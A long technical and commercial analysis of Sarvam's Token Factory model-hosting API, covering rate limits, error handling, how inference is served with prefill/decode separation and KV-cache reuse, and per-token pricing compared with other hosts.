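The API sometimes accepts a setting and then ignores or changes it. This is worse than rejecting the setting, because a programmer learns of a rejection at once but can take months to notice that a setting has no effect. The Conversations variant accepts a reasoning level but ignores it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treats "medium" as "high", so a customer that asks for moderate reasoning may pay for more reasoning than it expected. With Gemma, a customer can label all the requests in a conversation so that they reuse the same cache, but Sarvam 105B, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ignore the label.

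### Access and request limits

A customer can use the serverless models within minutes of creating a key. To use a Provisioned Throughput model, the customer first writes to Sarvam with the model's name and the expected volume, and Sarvam then opens the model to every key in the organisation. Sarvam lists these models at a price per token, like the serverless ones, whereas Amazon and Microsoft use similar names for reserved capacity that customers pay for by the hour.

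Sarvam doesn't say why it divides the catalogue this way. For the biggest models, it probably doesn't want to keep a group of expensive GPUs idle for customers who may never come. That can't be the reason for a small model like EmbeddingGemma 2. The division had also changed by 1 December. Sarvam then listed Qwen 3.8 27B with the serverless models instead of those on Provisioned Throughput, so it had probably opened the model to everyone.

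Sarvam limits how many requests per minute a customer can send to the serverless models. The limit depends on the customer's plan, according to Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* as of 26 November.

| Models | Pay as you go | Pro | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sarvam 105B, Sarvam 105B Conversations | 60 | 200 | 300 |

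Sarvam's own model, Sarvam 105B, has a higher limit than the other models on the cheapest plan and a lower one only on Growth. Sarvam says its model has lower limits because it needs so much computing power, but it isn't obvious why it would need more than GLM-5.3, for which Sarvam charges more than ten times as much per token. Sarvam may have written the explanation before it added the other models.

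A voice agent that calls the model once every ten seconds uses six requests a minute, so a Growth customer with 300 requests a minute can hold about 50 phone conversations at once. A larger operation would need a special arrangement with Sarvam.

The allowance refills steadily instead of resetting each minute. At 50 requests a minute, one request becomes available every 1.2 seconds. A customer that has used up its allowance in a burst can continue almost immediately, but only at that pace.

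In its catalogue of 21 November, Sarvam said that these limits apply to each API key, but on 26 November it said that they apply to the whole account, with all keys sharing one allowance. A pay-as-you-go customer with five keys would get 250 requests a minute under the first rule and 50 under the second. The later statement is safer to plan with because it is more detailed and explicitly rules out a separate limit for each key. Customers can see their actual limits in the dashboard.

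Sarvam also limits the length of answers, at least for its own models on version 1, to 4,096 tokens on the "Starter" plan, 16,384 on Pro and 128,000 on Business. It no longer lists a Starter plan, and "Starter" is presumably the old name for pay as you go.

### When a request fails

A failed request returns a status code that indicates the cause. If the customer has exceeded its limit (429) or the model is overloaded (503), the program should wait and try again, doubling the wait after each failure so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. OpenAI's client can do this automatically. If the customer has run out of credit (402), retries will fail until somebody pays. A wrong or missing key produces 403, where OpenAI's API uses 401, so software written for OpenAI may not recognise the problem.

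Model names are case-sensitive, and an unknown name returns a 404 error. Most Provisioned Throughput models also return 404 to customers without permission to use them, so it can be hard to tell a misspelled name from a missing agreement. The exception is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which returns a message that the customer's organisation does not have access. The API also rejects a request if the prompt plus the maximum answer length exceeds the context window, even if the actual answer would have been short.

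LiteLLM is a library that lets programs call many companies' models in one format. Its developers' guide, *Sarvam.ai* (2026), reports that as of 30 November some requests to Sarvam 105B on version 2 stalled without an answer, and that LiteLLM would by default wait ten minutes before giving up. LiteLLM therefore sends requests for Sarvam's own models to version 1. Customers who need version 2 can set a shorter waiting time and have the program try again.

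A model that spends its whole token limit on reasoning returns an empty answer. This failure is the hardest to spot because the API reports the request as a success. GLM-5.3 is especially prone to it because it reasons at the highest level by default, and Sarvam sets a limit of 2,048 tokens if the request doesn't include one. A difficult question can easily use that up before the model starts its answer.

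Customers can avoid this by setting a limit of at least several thousand tokens, or by choosing a lower level of reasoning for simple jobs such as sorting messages. Gemma and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have no such small default, so customers need to set a limit to avoid paying for overly long answers. In either case, the program should check `finish_reason`. The value "length" means that the model reached the limit, and if the answer field is also empty, the model used all the tokens on reasoning.

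## How the platform processes a request

Once a request arrives with a valid key, Sarvam has to run it on GPUs that hold the right model and are also serving many other requests. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) reports that Token Factory handles this with three layers. An inference engine runs the models. A cache stores the results of processing earlier prompts so the engine can reuse them. A control plane sends each request to suitable GPUs and adjusts capacity to demand.

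### What Sarvam has disclosed

Sarvam's documentation explains how to call the models but says little about the machines that run them. Two of the company's job adverts give more detail, though they may describe planned systems as well as existing ones. Sarvam AI's *Performance Engineer, Inference* (2026), posted on 10 August, mentions a fleet of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the generations of the H100 and the B200), spread over many machines and shared by many users. The new engineer would run prefill and decode on different machines, move the KV cache between them and route requests across them.

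Candidates must know the source code of SGLang, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM or Dynamo well enough to change it. All four are open-source programs for serving language models, so Sarvam probably runs a modified version of one of them. NVIDIA and Sarvam used SGLang for their joint tests early in the year.

Business Standard writes that the engine separates prefill from decode. This could mean that it treats them as distinct phases, which every engine does even when both run on the same chip, or that it runs them on different GPUs, which engineers call disaggregated serving. The advert makes it likely that Sarvam uses disaggregated serving for some models, but doesn't specify which.

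*NVIDIA Dynamo*, by the developers yuro-py and softmaxxer101, describes how a request passes through such a system. A front end puts the customer's messages in the format the model requires, splits them into tokens and checks them. A router picks one GPU for prefill, which builds the KV cache, and a second for decode. The system copies the KV cache to the second GPU, which generates the answer. The front end turns the answer's tokens back into text and sends it to the customer as it is generated. This is general practice, and Token Factory may differ in the details.

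### Why prefill needs computing power and decode needs fast memory

An H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers and read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. That means it can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a job does more than about 300 operations for each byte read, the chip's computing speed limits how fast the job runs. Otherwise, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory.

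When decoding for a single conversation, the GPU reads every active parameter to write each token. Each parameter takes up two bytes, and the GPU uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the chip's computing units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

In prefill, the GPU reads each parameter once and uses it for every token in the prompt that needs it. Sarvam 105B sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so in a block of 8,000 tokens, each expert receives 500 on average. The GPU then does about 500 operations for each byte of an expert it reads, and computing speed becomes the limit. For the parts of the model that process every token, it does about 8,000 operations per byte.

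The engine can improve decode by batching, which means generating the next token for many conversations in the same step. With 64 conversations, the parts that all tokens pass through do 64 operations per byte. But each expert still receives only four tokens on average, so memory remains the limit by a wide margin.

Batching also doesn't help with the KV cache, since each conversation has its own and the GPU has to read it for every new token. Its size for Sarvam 105B can be estimated. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 105B FP8*, a description published with the weights, gives a "head dimension" of 576, and NVIDIA reports 32 layers and a method of compression similar to DeepSeek-V3's. In DeepSeek's method, 576 would be the count of numbers stored for each token in each layer:

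576 numbers × 32 layers × 2 bytes = 36,864 bytes per token

A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs about 3.7 gigabytes of memory. Together, 64 such conversations need 236 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Long conversations can therefore fill the GPUs' memory well before the batch is large enough to keep their computing units busy.

### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding uses the idle computing units. A much smaller "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The engine keeps the predicted tokens up to the first wrong one, replaces that one with the large model's token, and repeats the process. With the right checking rule, the quality of the answer doesn't change.

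Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens, and each guess has an 80 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones were. One pass of the large model then produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ tokens on average, or about 3.4. At 50 per cent, it produces about 1.9. A draft model trained mostly on English may well guess badly in Tamil, which would be a good reason for an Indian host to train its own. Sarvam AI wants its new engineer to train draft models and tune them on the requests customers send. It is unclear whether Token Factory already uses them.

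The method helps less on a busy server, because each wrong guess wastes computation and a GPU processing a large batch has less to spare. Mixture-of-experts models also have a problem when only one conversation is running. Five tokens may go to 40 different experts, compared with 8 for a single token, so the GPU has to read more parameters in each pass.

### Running the two phases on separate GPUs

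When the same GPUs handle both phases, a long prompt can interrupt other users' answers. Passing 100,000 tokens through Sarvam 105B takes about 2 quadrillion operations, two per token for each of the 10.3 billion active parameters. (The cloud company Vultr also gives 10.3 billion for the March release, so the apparent rise from 9 billion in November was only a different way of counting.) Four H100s running at half their top speed would need a second for this, plus time to compare the tokens with one another. A voice agent on the same GPUs would fall silent mid-sentence during that time.

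One remedy is to cut the long prompt into chunks and process each chunk together with the next decode step of the other conversations. This makes the pauses much shorter, though each step takes a little longer. Disaggregated serving removes the pauses because the decode GPUs never process a long prompt. The operator can also choose different settings for each group of GPUs, and add prefill GPUs if customers start sending longer documents.

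Separation also has drawbacks. Each group of GPUs needs its own copy of the model, so the smallest separated setup for Sarvam 105B in the two-byte format takes six H100s instead of three. If customers suddenly ask for long answers to short questions, the prefill GPUs sit idle while the decode GPUs are overloaded.

The system also has to move the KV cache between servers. For the 100,000-token prompt, the cache is 3.7 gigabytes, and sending it takes about 0.07 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, a common speed between H100 servers. That is short compared with a prefill of more than a second, and the system can hide much of the delay by sending the first layers while it computes the later ones. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit network, the transfer would take three seconds and cancel the benefit. Sarvam seems to have at least some of the faster networking, since NVIDIA lists its InfiniBand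 networking among the equipment in Sarvam's earlier system.

There is very little to gain for a 200-token question, because prefill takes only a few milliseconds and nobody notices the interruption. A second copy of the model would be better used to serve more customers.

### Reusing the start of a conversation

The customer's program sends the whole conversation again at every turn. Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads* treats this as the central problem in serving agents, which may take dozens of turns to finish a task. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but the program has sent 2.55 million in total. Without reusing earlier computation, the model would have to process all 2.55 million.

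Consider a turn in which the program sends 100,000 tokens, and the model has read the first 90,000 before. The usual procedure has these steps:

1. The front end cuts the text into tokens.
2. The system compares them, from the beginning, with the prompts in its cache. NVIDIA describes SGLang's method, which arranges stored prompts as a tree in which prompts that begin alike share a branch. The system follows the branch until the new prompt departs from it, here after 90,000 tokens.
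3. If the keys and values for those tokens are no longer in GPU memory, the system loads them from wherever it has stored them. For Sarvam 105B that is about 3.3 gigabytes.
4. The model processes the remaining 10,000 tokens, using the stored keys and values of the earlier ones.
5. Decode begins as usual, and the system keeps the new keys and values for the next turn.

Reuse saves a little less than 90 per cent of the work. The model passes only a tenth of the tokens through its parameters, but it still has to compare each of those tokens with everything before it. Reuse cuts the number of pairs to compare by 81 per cent, from about 5 billion to 950 million, of which 900 million are between new and old tokens and 50 million are among the new ones. In very long conversations, these comparisons make up much of the total work.

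Only the beginning of a prompt can be reused in this way. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so if one word changes near the start, the platform has to recompute everything after it. Putting the current time at the top of the system message prevents this reuse on every request, which a programmer can fix by moving the time to the end of the prompt.

The stored results also work only with the weights that produced them. A customer can switch from GLM-5.3 to DeepSeek mid-conversation by changing one line of code, but DeepSeek then has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. When Sarvam deployed the new weights for Sarvam 105B in November, the results stored from the old weights became unusable.

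A host also cannot keep every result in memory. The four-bit version of the upgraded Sarvam 105B leaves about 30 gigabytes free on a 96-gigabyte card, enough for at most eight conversations of 100,000 tokens. Hosts usually discard the results that have gone unused the longest, or move them to cheaper memory. If a customer returns to a conversation after a break, the model may have to process it again.

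### Where to send the next turn

Suppose two machines, A and B, can each read 50,000 tokens a second, and only A holds the stored results for the 90,000 tokens. Prefill for the next turn takes 0.2 seconds on A and 2 seconds on B. The customer gets an answer sooner from A unless its queue is at least 1.8 seconds longer than B's.

The router also has to account for other customers, because sending the turn to B uses an extra 1.8 seconds of machine time. That delays nobody if B would otherwise be idle, but if the whole service is busy, everyone behind that request waits longer. It can therefore be better to keep the turn in A's queue at busy times, even when B would answer this customer sooner.

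Reusing the cache conflicts most with spreading the load when many customers' requests share the same opening. A bank's voice agent might begin every call with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions. If the router chose machines by cache alone, it would send every call to the first machine that had processed those instructions, leaving the others idle. But B can process 3,000 tokens in 0.06 seconds, after which both machines have them cached. A sensible router therefore spreads requests with a short common opening across machines and keeps each long private conversation on the machine that already has it cached.

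A shared cache makes the choice easier. If B can fetch the 3.3 gigabytes from A or from a common store, it needs about 0.07 seconds for the transfer and 0.2 for the new tokens, so it's nearly as quick as A. Sarvam AI asks for experience with this kind of transfer and names as an example Mooncake, which Moonshot AI built to serve Kimi.

Most Token Factory customers can't influence this routing, because the label that keeps a conversation with its cache has no effect on Sarvam 105B, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The routing can affect their bills as well as their waiting times, since cached input on Sarvam 105B costs a fortieth of the normal input price.

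### Adding and removing capacity

The control plane also decides how many copies of each model to run. Sarvam AI's mid-2026 job advert, *Platform Engineer*, describes software that turns model weights into a working service, spreads requests across the copies, and adds more copies based on queue length and how busy the GPUs are. The software can introduce a new version gradually, by sending it a small share of requests, and return to the old one if something goes wrong.

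Sarvam trains its models on the same machines. Its training jobs occupy hundreds of GPUs at a time, and the advert mentions ways to interrupt them and reclaim the GPUs. This helps a host with uneven demand, because GPUs that process requests during the day can train models at night. It also makes Token Factory's customers and Sarvam's researchers compete for the same GPUs.

Adding capacity takes time. A new copy of Sarvam 105B in the two-byte format has to load 210 gigabytes of weights, which takes 21 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second, and it starts with an empty cache, so its first requests are slow. If a host waits for a queue to form before adding a copy, customers who arrive before the copy is ready wait longer or get the "model overloaded" error. NVIDIA says its software cut the time Sarvam needed to bring a new model into production from weeks to minutes, but a surge in demand requires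 a faster response.

### What NVIDIA and Sarvam measured

The most detailed figures on Sarvam's engine come from joint work that NVIDIA published in February 2026. To imitate voice agents, the engineers tested Sarvam 30B with prompts averaging 3,584 tokens and answers of 128. They aimed to serve as many requests at once as possible while producing the first token within one second and each later token within 15 milliseconds. They started with SGLang on two H100s, with half the model's experts on each GPU.

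The engineers first timed every operation in a single layer during prefill, with 32 requests running at once. The large multiplications were already fast. Much of the avoidable delay came from small jobs around them, such as choosing the experts for each token. The GPU did these jobs as a series of short programs, called kernels, and each one started up, read its data from memory and wrote the results back. They combined several kernels into one so the data stayed on the chip between steps.

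| Change | Chips | Gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts with combined kernels | Two H100s | From 560 to 134 microseconds per layer |
| Combining two steps that prepare the keys and queries | Two H100s | From 414 to 54 microseconds per layer |
| All kernel changes together | Two H100s | From 3,432 to 2,575 microseconds per layer |
| Mixing prefill and decode in the same batch | Two H100s | 15% higher total throughput |
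| Prefill on one GPU, decode on the other | Two H100s | 1.5 times as many tokens per second for each user |
| All the H100 work combined | H100 | About 2 times the original performance |
| Moving to Blackwell with four-bit weights | One Blackwell GPU | About 2 times again, or 4 times in total |

The first two changes account for 92 per cent of the time saved per layer. The experts' calculations, which take the most time, fell only from 1,103 to 1,080 microseconds. NVIDIA's figures show a 25 per cent cut in layer time, which makes prefill about a third faster, although its heading for this part gives the cut as 34 per cent.

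Saving 857 microseconds in each of the model's 18 expert layers shortens a pass by about 15 milliseconds. That is small compared with a one-second target, but it matters because requests queue. When each pass ends sooner, the requests behind it start sooner, so the GPUs can take on more requests before the slowest ones miss the target.

Mixing and separating the phases are alternatives, so their gains can't be multiplied. Separation worked best on the H100s. The engineers had stored each parameter in one byte, so the whole model fitted on a single H100. Giving each GPU its own copy also ended the constant exchange of tokens between the two chips, which may account for some of the gain credited to separation.

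On Blackwell, by contrast, a single GPU served the model most efficiently, without handing the decode phase to a second one. The fourfold gain applies when each user receives 75 tokens a second, or one about every 13 milliseconds. At faster speeds per user, moving to Blackwell brought a 2.8-fold gain instead of a twofold one. NVIDIA changed the chip and the number format together, so its totals don't show how much each contributed.

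None of these figures describes Token Factory today. It has never offered Sarvam 30B, which Sarvam withdrew before the beta. The traffic was also unusual, with 28 input tokens for each output token. GLM-5.3 always reasons before it answers, so it may write thousands of tokens in reply to a short question, and faster prefill would hardly help. NVIDIA warns that mixing the phases may be a bad idea when answers are long.

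Sarvam's March post on the two models gives larger numbers. On H100s, Sarvam reports three to six times the throughput per GPU of a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, and up to ten times for text in Indian languages, where Sarvam's tokeniser needs fewer tokens. These gains reflect differences between the models as well as the engine. The post lists disaggregated serving among Sarvam's improvements, but the company measured these speeds without it. The only figure for the current Sarvam 105B is a claim, which Faisal reports, that it generates twice as many tokens per second on one GPU as before.

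### How much separation and shared caches can add

The best recent evidence on systems of this kind comes from Together AI, a competitor of Sarvam. *Cache-aware prefill–decode disaggregation* (2026) examines what happens when requests with very different needs share the prefill GPUs of a service that already separates prefill from decode. A "cold" request with 100,000 tokens of new text occupies those GPUs for seconds. A "warm" request, which continues an earlier conversation, needs a fraction of that time but has to wait behind the cold one.

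Together AI therefore gave cold requests their own GPUs. Its router estimates how much of each prompt is in the cache and sends the request to the cold or warm group accordingly. The cold group writes its results to a store that the whole cluster can reach. When a later request contains the same text, a GPU in the warm group fetches the results from that store. If the text appears again soon, the results may still be in that machine's own memory. A context that took seconds to process the first time then takes a few hundred milliseconds.

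Together AI tested the two systems by simulating coding agents working on a large codebase. Each system used three groups of four B200s. The standard system used two groups for prefill and one for decode, while the new one used one group each for cold prefill, warm prefill and decode. Together AI raised the load in steps, holding each for ten minutes. The new system sustained 35 to 40 per cent more requests before the queues grew out of control.

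At light load, the median wait for the first token was about the same in both systems, as expected, since separate queues help only when requests have to wait. At moderate load, the slowest tenth of requests also had similar waits in both. The new arrangement can't help much when nearly all of a service's requests are cold, and might perform worse, because the GPUs reserved for warm requests would be mostly idle. Together AI tested with artificial requests and doesn't report what share were warm, so the 40 per cent figure may not apply to other traffic.

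Sarvam could plausibly get gains of this size on GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the models it recommends for agents and long documents. It would need enough customers to keep several groups of GPUs busy with the same model. The service launched only weeks ago and offers a dozen models, so it may not have enough customers for each. In that case, a shared cache would still shorten the wait for customers with long conversations, but splitting the GPUs into more groups would mostly leave some of them idle.

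## Prices and what typical requests cost

Sarvam has three rates per token: one for fresh input (the part of a prompt that is not in the cache), one for cached input and one for output. Sarvam AI listed these prices on 26 November 2026, in rupees per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B and 105B Conversations* | 10 | 0.25 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* | 14 | 0.25 | 55 |
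| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Interactive | 25 | 0.50 | 105 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.50 | 2.50 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18 | 5 | 230 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 | 10 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 115 | 4 | 350 |
| GLM-5.3 | 126 | 20 | 390 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 200 | 20 | 950 |
| Sarvam Prism | 4 | none | 0 |
| Clef | 20 | none | none |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 2 | none | none |

Prices marked with an asterisk are introductory and last until the end of 2026. Sarvam lists no prices for 2027. GST, India's goods and services tax, is extra.

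Reasoning tokens are billed as output, so a short answer can be expensive. If GLM-5.3 reasons for 3,000 tokens and then gives a 100-token reply, the output costs ₹1.21, and ₹0.04 of that is for the reply.

The last three models don't generate text, so customers pay only for input. Prism counts a text's tokens only once, no matter how many questions the customer asks about it. Three short questions about a 1,000-token message cost a little over ₹0.004. With EmbeddingGemma 2, a company could process 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each for ₹20.

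### Credits and plans

Customers pay with prepaid credits, which work for all of Sarvam's APIs and never expire. A new account comes with ₹100 of free credit. Sarvam AI cut this from ₹1,000 in May, before the beta.

Pay as you go has no monthly fee. Pro costs ₹9,999 a month, Growth ₹49,999 and Business ₹199,999, and Sarvam negotiates Enterprise contracts individually. Language models cost the same on every plan, so a company that uses only language models pays the monthly fee for higher request limits, better support and any credits included in the plan.

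Business customers get their whole fee back as credits. It is less clear what Pro and Growth customers get. Sarvam AI's *API Pricing* describes an older scheme in which a customer paid ₹10,000 for Pro and received 11,000 credits. Sarvam still promises bonus credits on higher plans but now gives an amount only for Business. It would be sensible to ask before paying, since without credits, Pro is an expensive way to go from 50 requests a minute to 200.

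### The cost of one long request

Consider an assistant that is partway through a set of documents. Its next request has 100,000 tokens of input, 90,000 of them cached, and the model writes 2,000 tokens, including any reasoning. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 the cost is:

- fresh input: 10,000 tokens at ₹14 per million = ₹0.14
- cached input: 90,000 tokens at ₹0.25 per million = ₹0.02
- output: 2,000 tokens at ₹55 per million = ₹0.11

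That makes ₹0.27. The same calculation for the other models, with and without the cache, gives:

| Model | 90,000 tokens cached | Nothing cached |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | ₹0.17 | ₹1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | ₹0.27 | ₹1.51 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | ₹0.45 | ₹1.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Interactive | ₹0.51 | ₹2.71 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | ₹1.09 | ₹2.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ₹1.43 | ₹3.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ₹2.21 | ₹12.20 |
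| GLM-5.3 | ₹3.84 | ₹13.38 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ₹5.70 | ₹21.90 |

Sarvam's own model is the cheapest with or without caching, although this request already fills most of its 128,000-token window. Among the other companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheapest with the cache and GLM-5.3 Flash without it. GLM-5.3 Flash costs slightly less than DeepSeek for fresh input and output, but ten times as much for cached input. For a request of this size, DeepSeek becomes cheaper once about a quarter of the prompt is cached.

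V4.1 Flash's small KV cache helps explain DeepSeek's low cached rate. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the cache takes up a quarter as much GPU memory as the previous generation's and an eighth as much disk space. The model also uses 8 billion active parameters to process input and 16 billion to generate output, so each input token takes about half as much computing as an output token.

The difference grows over a long job. The agent from the previous section runs for 50 turns, adds 2,000 tokens each time and sends 2.55 million tokens in total. If the cache works perfectly, 2.45 million of those are cached, and the input costs about ₹2 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ₹7.50 on GLM-5.3 Flash and ₹62 on GLM-5.3. With no cache, it costs about ₹36, ₹34 and ₹321 respectively. The cost of a real job will fall in between.

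The comparison also assumes every model writes 2,000 tokens, which is unlikely because by default GLM-5.3 reasons at its highest level and Sarvam 105B at its lowest. If GLM-5.3 wrote 10,000 tokens, the request would cost ₹6.96 instead of ₹3.84. Customers testing models on their own tasks should therefore compare total bills as well as rates.

### A minute on the phone

In a voice agent, the language model is a very small part of the cost. Suppose the agent talks for half of each minute, saying about 75 English words (450 characters) in four short replies. Each request contains 3,500 cached tokens of instructions and conversation and 100 new tokens. On the Conversations variant, the language model then costs about ₹0.01 a minute, or ₹0.15 if nothing is cached.

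Turning the caller's speech into text costs ₹0.49 a minute on pay as you go. Speaking the replies with Bulbul v4 Flash, at ₹2 per 1,000 characters, costs another ₹0.90. The total is about ₹1.40 a minute, excluding the phone line. Sarvam also sells ready-made voice agents from ₹3 a minute.

The voice model, Bulbul v4 Flash, cost ₹1 per 1,000 characters on Sarvam AI's 24 November price list. By 26 November, Sarvam had doubled that price and cut the price of the language model. A voice agent like this one would have cost more after these changes.

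### Paying for speed

Sarvam sells DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 at two speeds. As of 24 November, Sarvam AI says the standard version generates about 80 tokens a second and the interactive version more than 200. Both accept the same inputs, and users can call either with any API key.

Once the model has read the prompt, a 2,000-token answer takes about 25 seconds on the standard version and under 10 on the interactive one. The output costs ₹0.11 on standard and ₹0.21 on interactive. With caching, the whole example request costs ₹0.27 on standard and ₹0.51 on interactive, so the customer pays ₹0.23 more to save at least 15 seconds.

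The interactive version is worth the extra cost if a person is waiting, especially when the model reasons before answering. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are reasoning, the user waits almost 19 seconds for the first word of the answer on the standard version and at most 7.5 seconds on the interactive one. The faster version is a waste of money for a batch of documents processed overnight.

Sarvam probably charges more because it runs the interactive version with smaller batches, so each customer covers a larger share of a GPU's cost.

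### Price changes since the summer

Sarvam 105B has become more expensive for some customers and cheaper for others. Sarvam AI's *Pricing* lists the rates as of 13 July, shortly before the beta. The last two columns show what the example request costs at each set of rates.

| Date | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Request with cache | Request without cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | ₹4 | ₹2.50 | ₹16 | ₹0.30 | ₹0.43 |
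| 24 November | ₹15 | ₹5 | ₹60 | ₹0.72 | ₹1.62 |
| 26 November | ₹10 | ₹0.25 | ₹25 | ₹0.17 | ₹1.05 |

Between July and November, Sarvam nearly quadrupled the price of fresh input and output. The current introductory price reverses only part of that increase. Compared with July, fresh input still costs two and a half times as much, output about one and a half times as much, and cached input a tenth as much. A request with a 100,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer now costs less than in July only if at least three quarters of the prompt is cached. Customers who send short, unrelated questions pay more than in July, though they also get a better model because of the November upgrade.

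Faisal reported that Sarvam announced a price cut of about two thirds. Compared with 24 November, the price of fresh input fell by a third, output by 58 per cent and cached input by 95 per cent. Sarvam must have assumed some caching, because a request without cached tokens became at most 58 per cent cheaper.

Sarvam-M, the model built on Mistral Small, was free on the API until Sarvam withdrew it in June.

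As of 2 September, during the beta, Sarvam AI charged ₹19.80 for fresh input, ₹0.63 for cached input and ₹59.40 for output on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its successor, V4.1 Flash 1017, started at ₹25, ₹0.50 and ₹105 respectively. By 20 November, Sarvam AI had cut these to the current ₹14, ₹0.25 and ₹55.

The interactive version now costs the same as the standard version did before Sarvam cut its price. Sarvam may have split the old service in two, so that customers who stayed on the standard version got slower answers along with the lower price. This is a guess, because Sarvam doesn't say how fast the standard version was before the cut.

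Sarvam announced the DeepSeek price cut without an end date and labelled the new price as introductory within days. On 24 November the label was on DeepSeek's documentation page but not yet in the general price list. A company that switched to the model as soon as the price fell may not know that the price is temporary.

GLM prices have changed little since the beta, when GLM-5.2 cost ₹128.10 for fresh input, ₹23.79 for cached input and ₹402.60 for output. GLM-5.3 is a few per cent cheaper on fresh input and output and 16 per cent cheaper on cached input.

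The expiry of the introductory prices matters more than any of this. If Sarvam 105B returns to its 24 November price, the example request will cost ₹0.72, more than four times as much as now. The same request would cost ₹0.51 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its old price and ₹0.45 on GLM-5.3 Flash, which has no introductory price and would then be the cheapest of the three. Sarvam may instead extend the offer or set new prices.

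### How other hosts compare

The comparisons here use ₹94 to the dollar, the rate LiteLLM's developers used to convert Sarvam's prices on 30 November. All the prices compared exclude tax.

DeepSeek charges different prices at different times of day. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, an entry in Merge's catalogue of models and hosts, lists prices for DeepSeek and eight other hosts on the same date. According to Yotta Labs (2026), DeepSeek had replaced the original V4.1 Flash with the 1017 version on 17 October at the same price, so DeepSeek's prices apply to the version Sarvam sells. The other hosts may be running either version.

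| Host | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Request with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, off-peak | ₹9.87 | ₹0.20 | ₹39.48 | ₹0.20 |
| DeepInfra, with a 30% discount | ₹13.16 | ₹0.39 | ₹39.48 | ₹0.25 |
| Luminal | ₹12.69 | ₹0.25 | ₹50.76 | ₹0.25 |
| Sarvam | ₹14.00 | ₹0.25 | ₹55.00 | ₹0.27 |
| DeepSeek and Particle AI, off-peak | ₹14.10 | ₹0.28 | ₹56.40 | ₹0.28 |
| Fireworks AI | ₹20.68 | ₹0.66 | ₹62.04 | ₹0.39 |
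| Pareto, peak | ₹22.56 | ₹0.45 | ₹90.24 | ₹0.45 |
| DeepSeek and Particle AI, peak; Novita AI; Telnyx | ₹28.20 | ₹0.56 | ₹112.80 | ₹0.56 |
| Baseten | ₹28.20 | ₹2.82 | ₹112.80 | ₹0.76 |

Sarvam's prices are almost the same as DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Its rate for cached input is 11 per cent lower, but that saves only ₹0.003 on the example request. Its rates for fresh input and output are also slightly lower, but that difference would disappear at ₹90 to the dollar.

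Sarvam costs about half as much as DeepSeek during DeepSeek's peak hours, which run from 6:30 to 9:30 and from 11:30 to 15:30 Indian time. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, as of 8 September, limits peak hours to weekdays. An Indian company whose staff use the model during office hours would therefore pay DeepSeek double for about half of the working day, while Sarvam charges the same price at all hours. Luminal also charges a flat price, which is slightly lower than Sarvam's.

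Sarvam seems to have set its beta price by converting DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's off-peak rates for V4 Flash were $0.22 for fresh input, $0.007 for cached input and $0.66 for output. Multiplied by 90, these equal Sarvam's three prices exactly. DeepSeek lowered its prices in September when it released V4.1 Flash. Sarvam first priced the new model close to DeepSeek's peak rate, and returned to the off-peak level only when it cut the price in November.

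Doubleword hosts six of the other models, so its prices are a useful comparison. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* gives its prices as of 23 November. A Sarvam price list from the next day has the same rates for these models as the current one. The table shows how much more or less Sarvam charges than Doubleword's real-time service.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
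| GLM-5.3 | 4% less | 24% less | 6% less |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4% less | 11% less | 4% less |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6% more | 6% more | 1% more |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% less | 67% less | 6% less |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 57% less | 33% more | 18% less |
| Gemma 4 31B | 210% more | 11% less | 174% more |

Doubleword rounds its prices to the cent, so the differences in the cached column are only approximate for the cheaper models.

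Sarvam and Doubleword charge similar prices for both GLM models and Kimi, but Gemma costs about three times as much on Sarvam. The gap is smaller for the example request, which costs ₹1.43 on Sarvam and ₹1.19 on Doubleword, because most of its tokens are cached and Doubleword gives no discount for cached input on Gemma. A customer who sends Gemma separate pictures with short questions would pay close to three times as much on Sarvam, because little of that input would be cached.

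Doubleword also offers a batch service at about half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours. The example request on GLM-5.3 would cost ₹2.26 with that service, compared with ₹3.84 on Sarvam, which lists no such discount for language models. Sarvam is therefore an expensive way to process a large archive of documents with no deadline, though customers who need their data to stay in India may still choose it.

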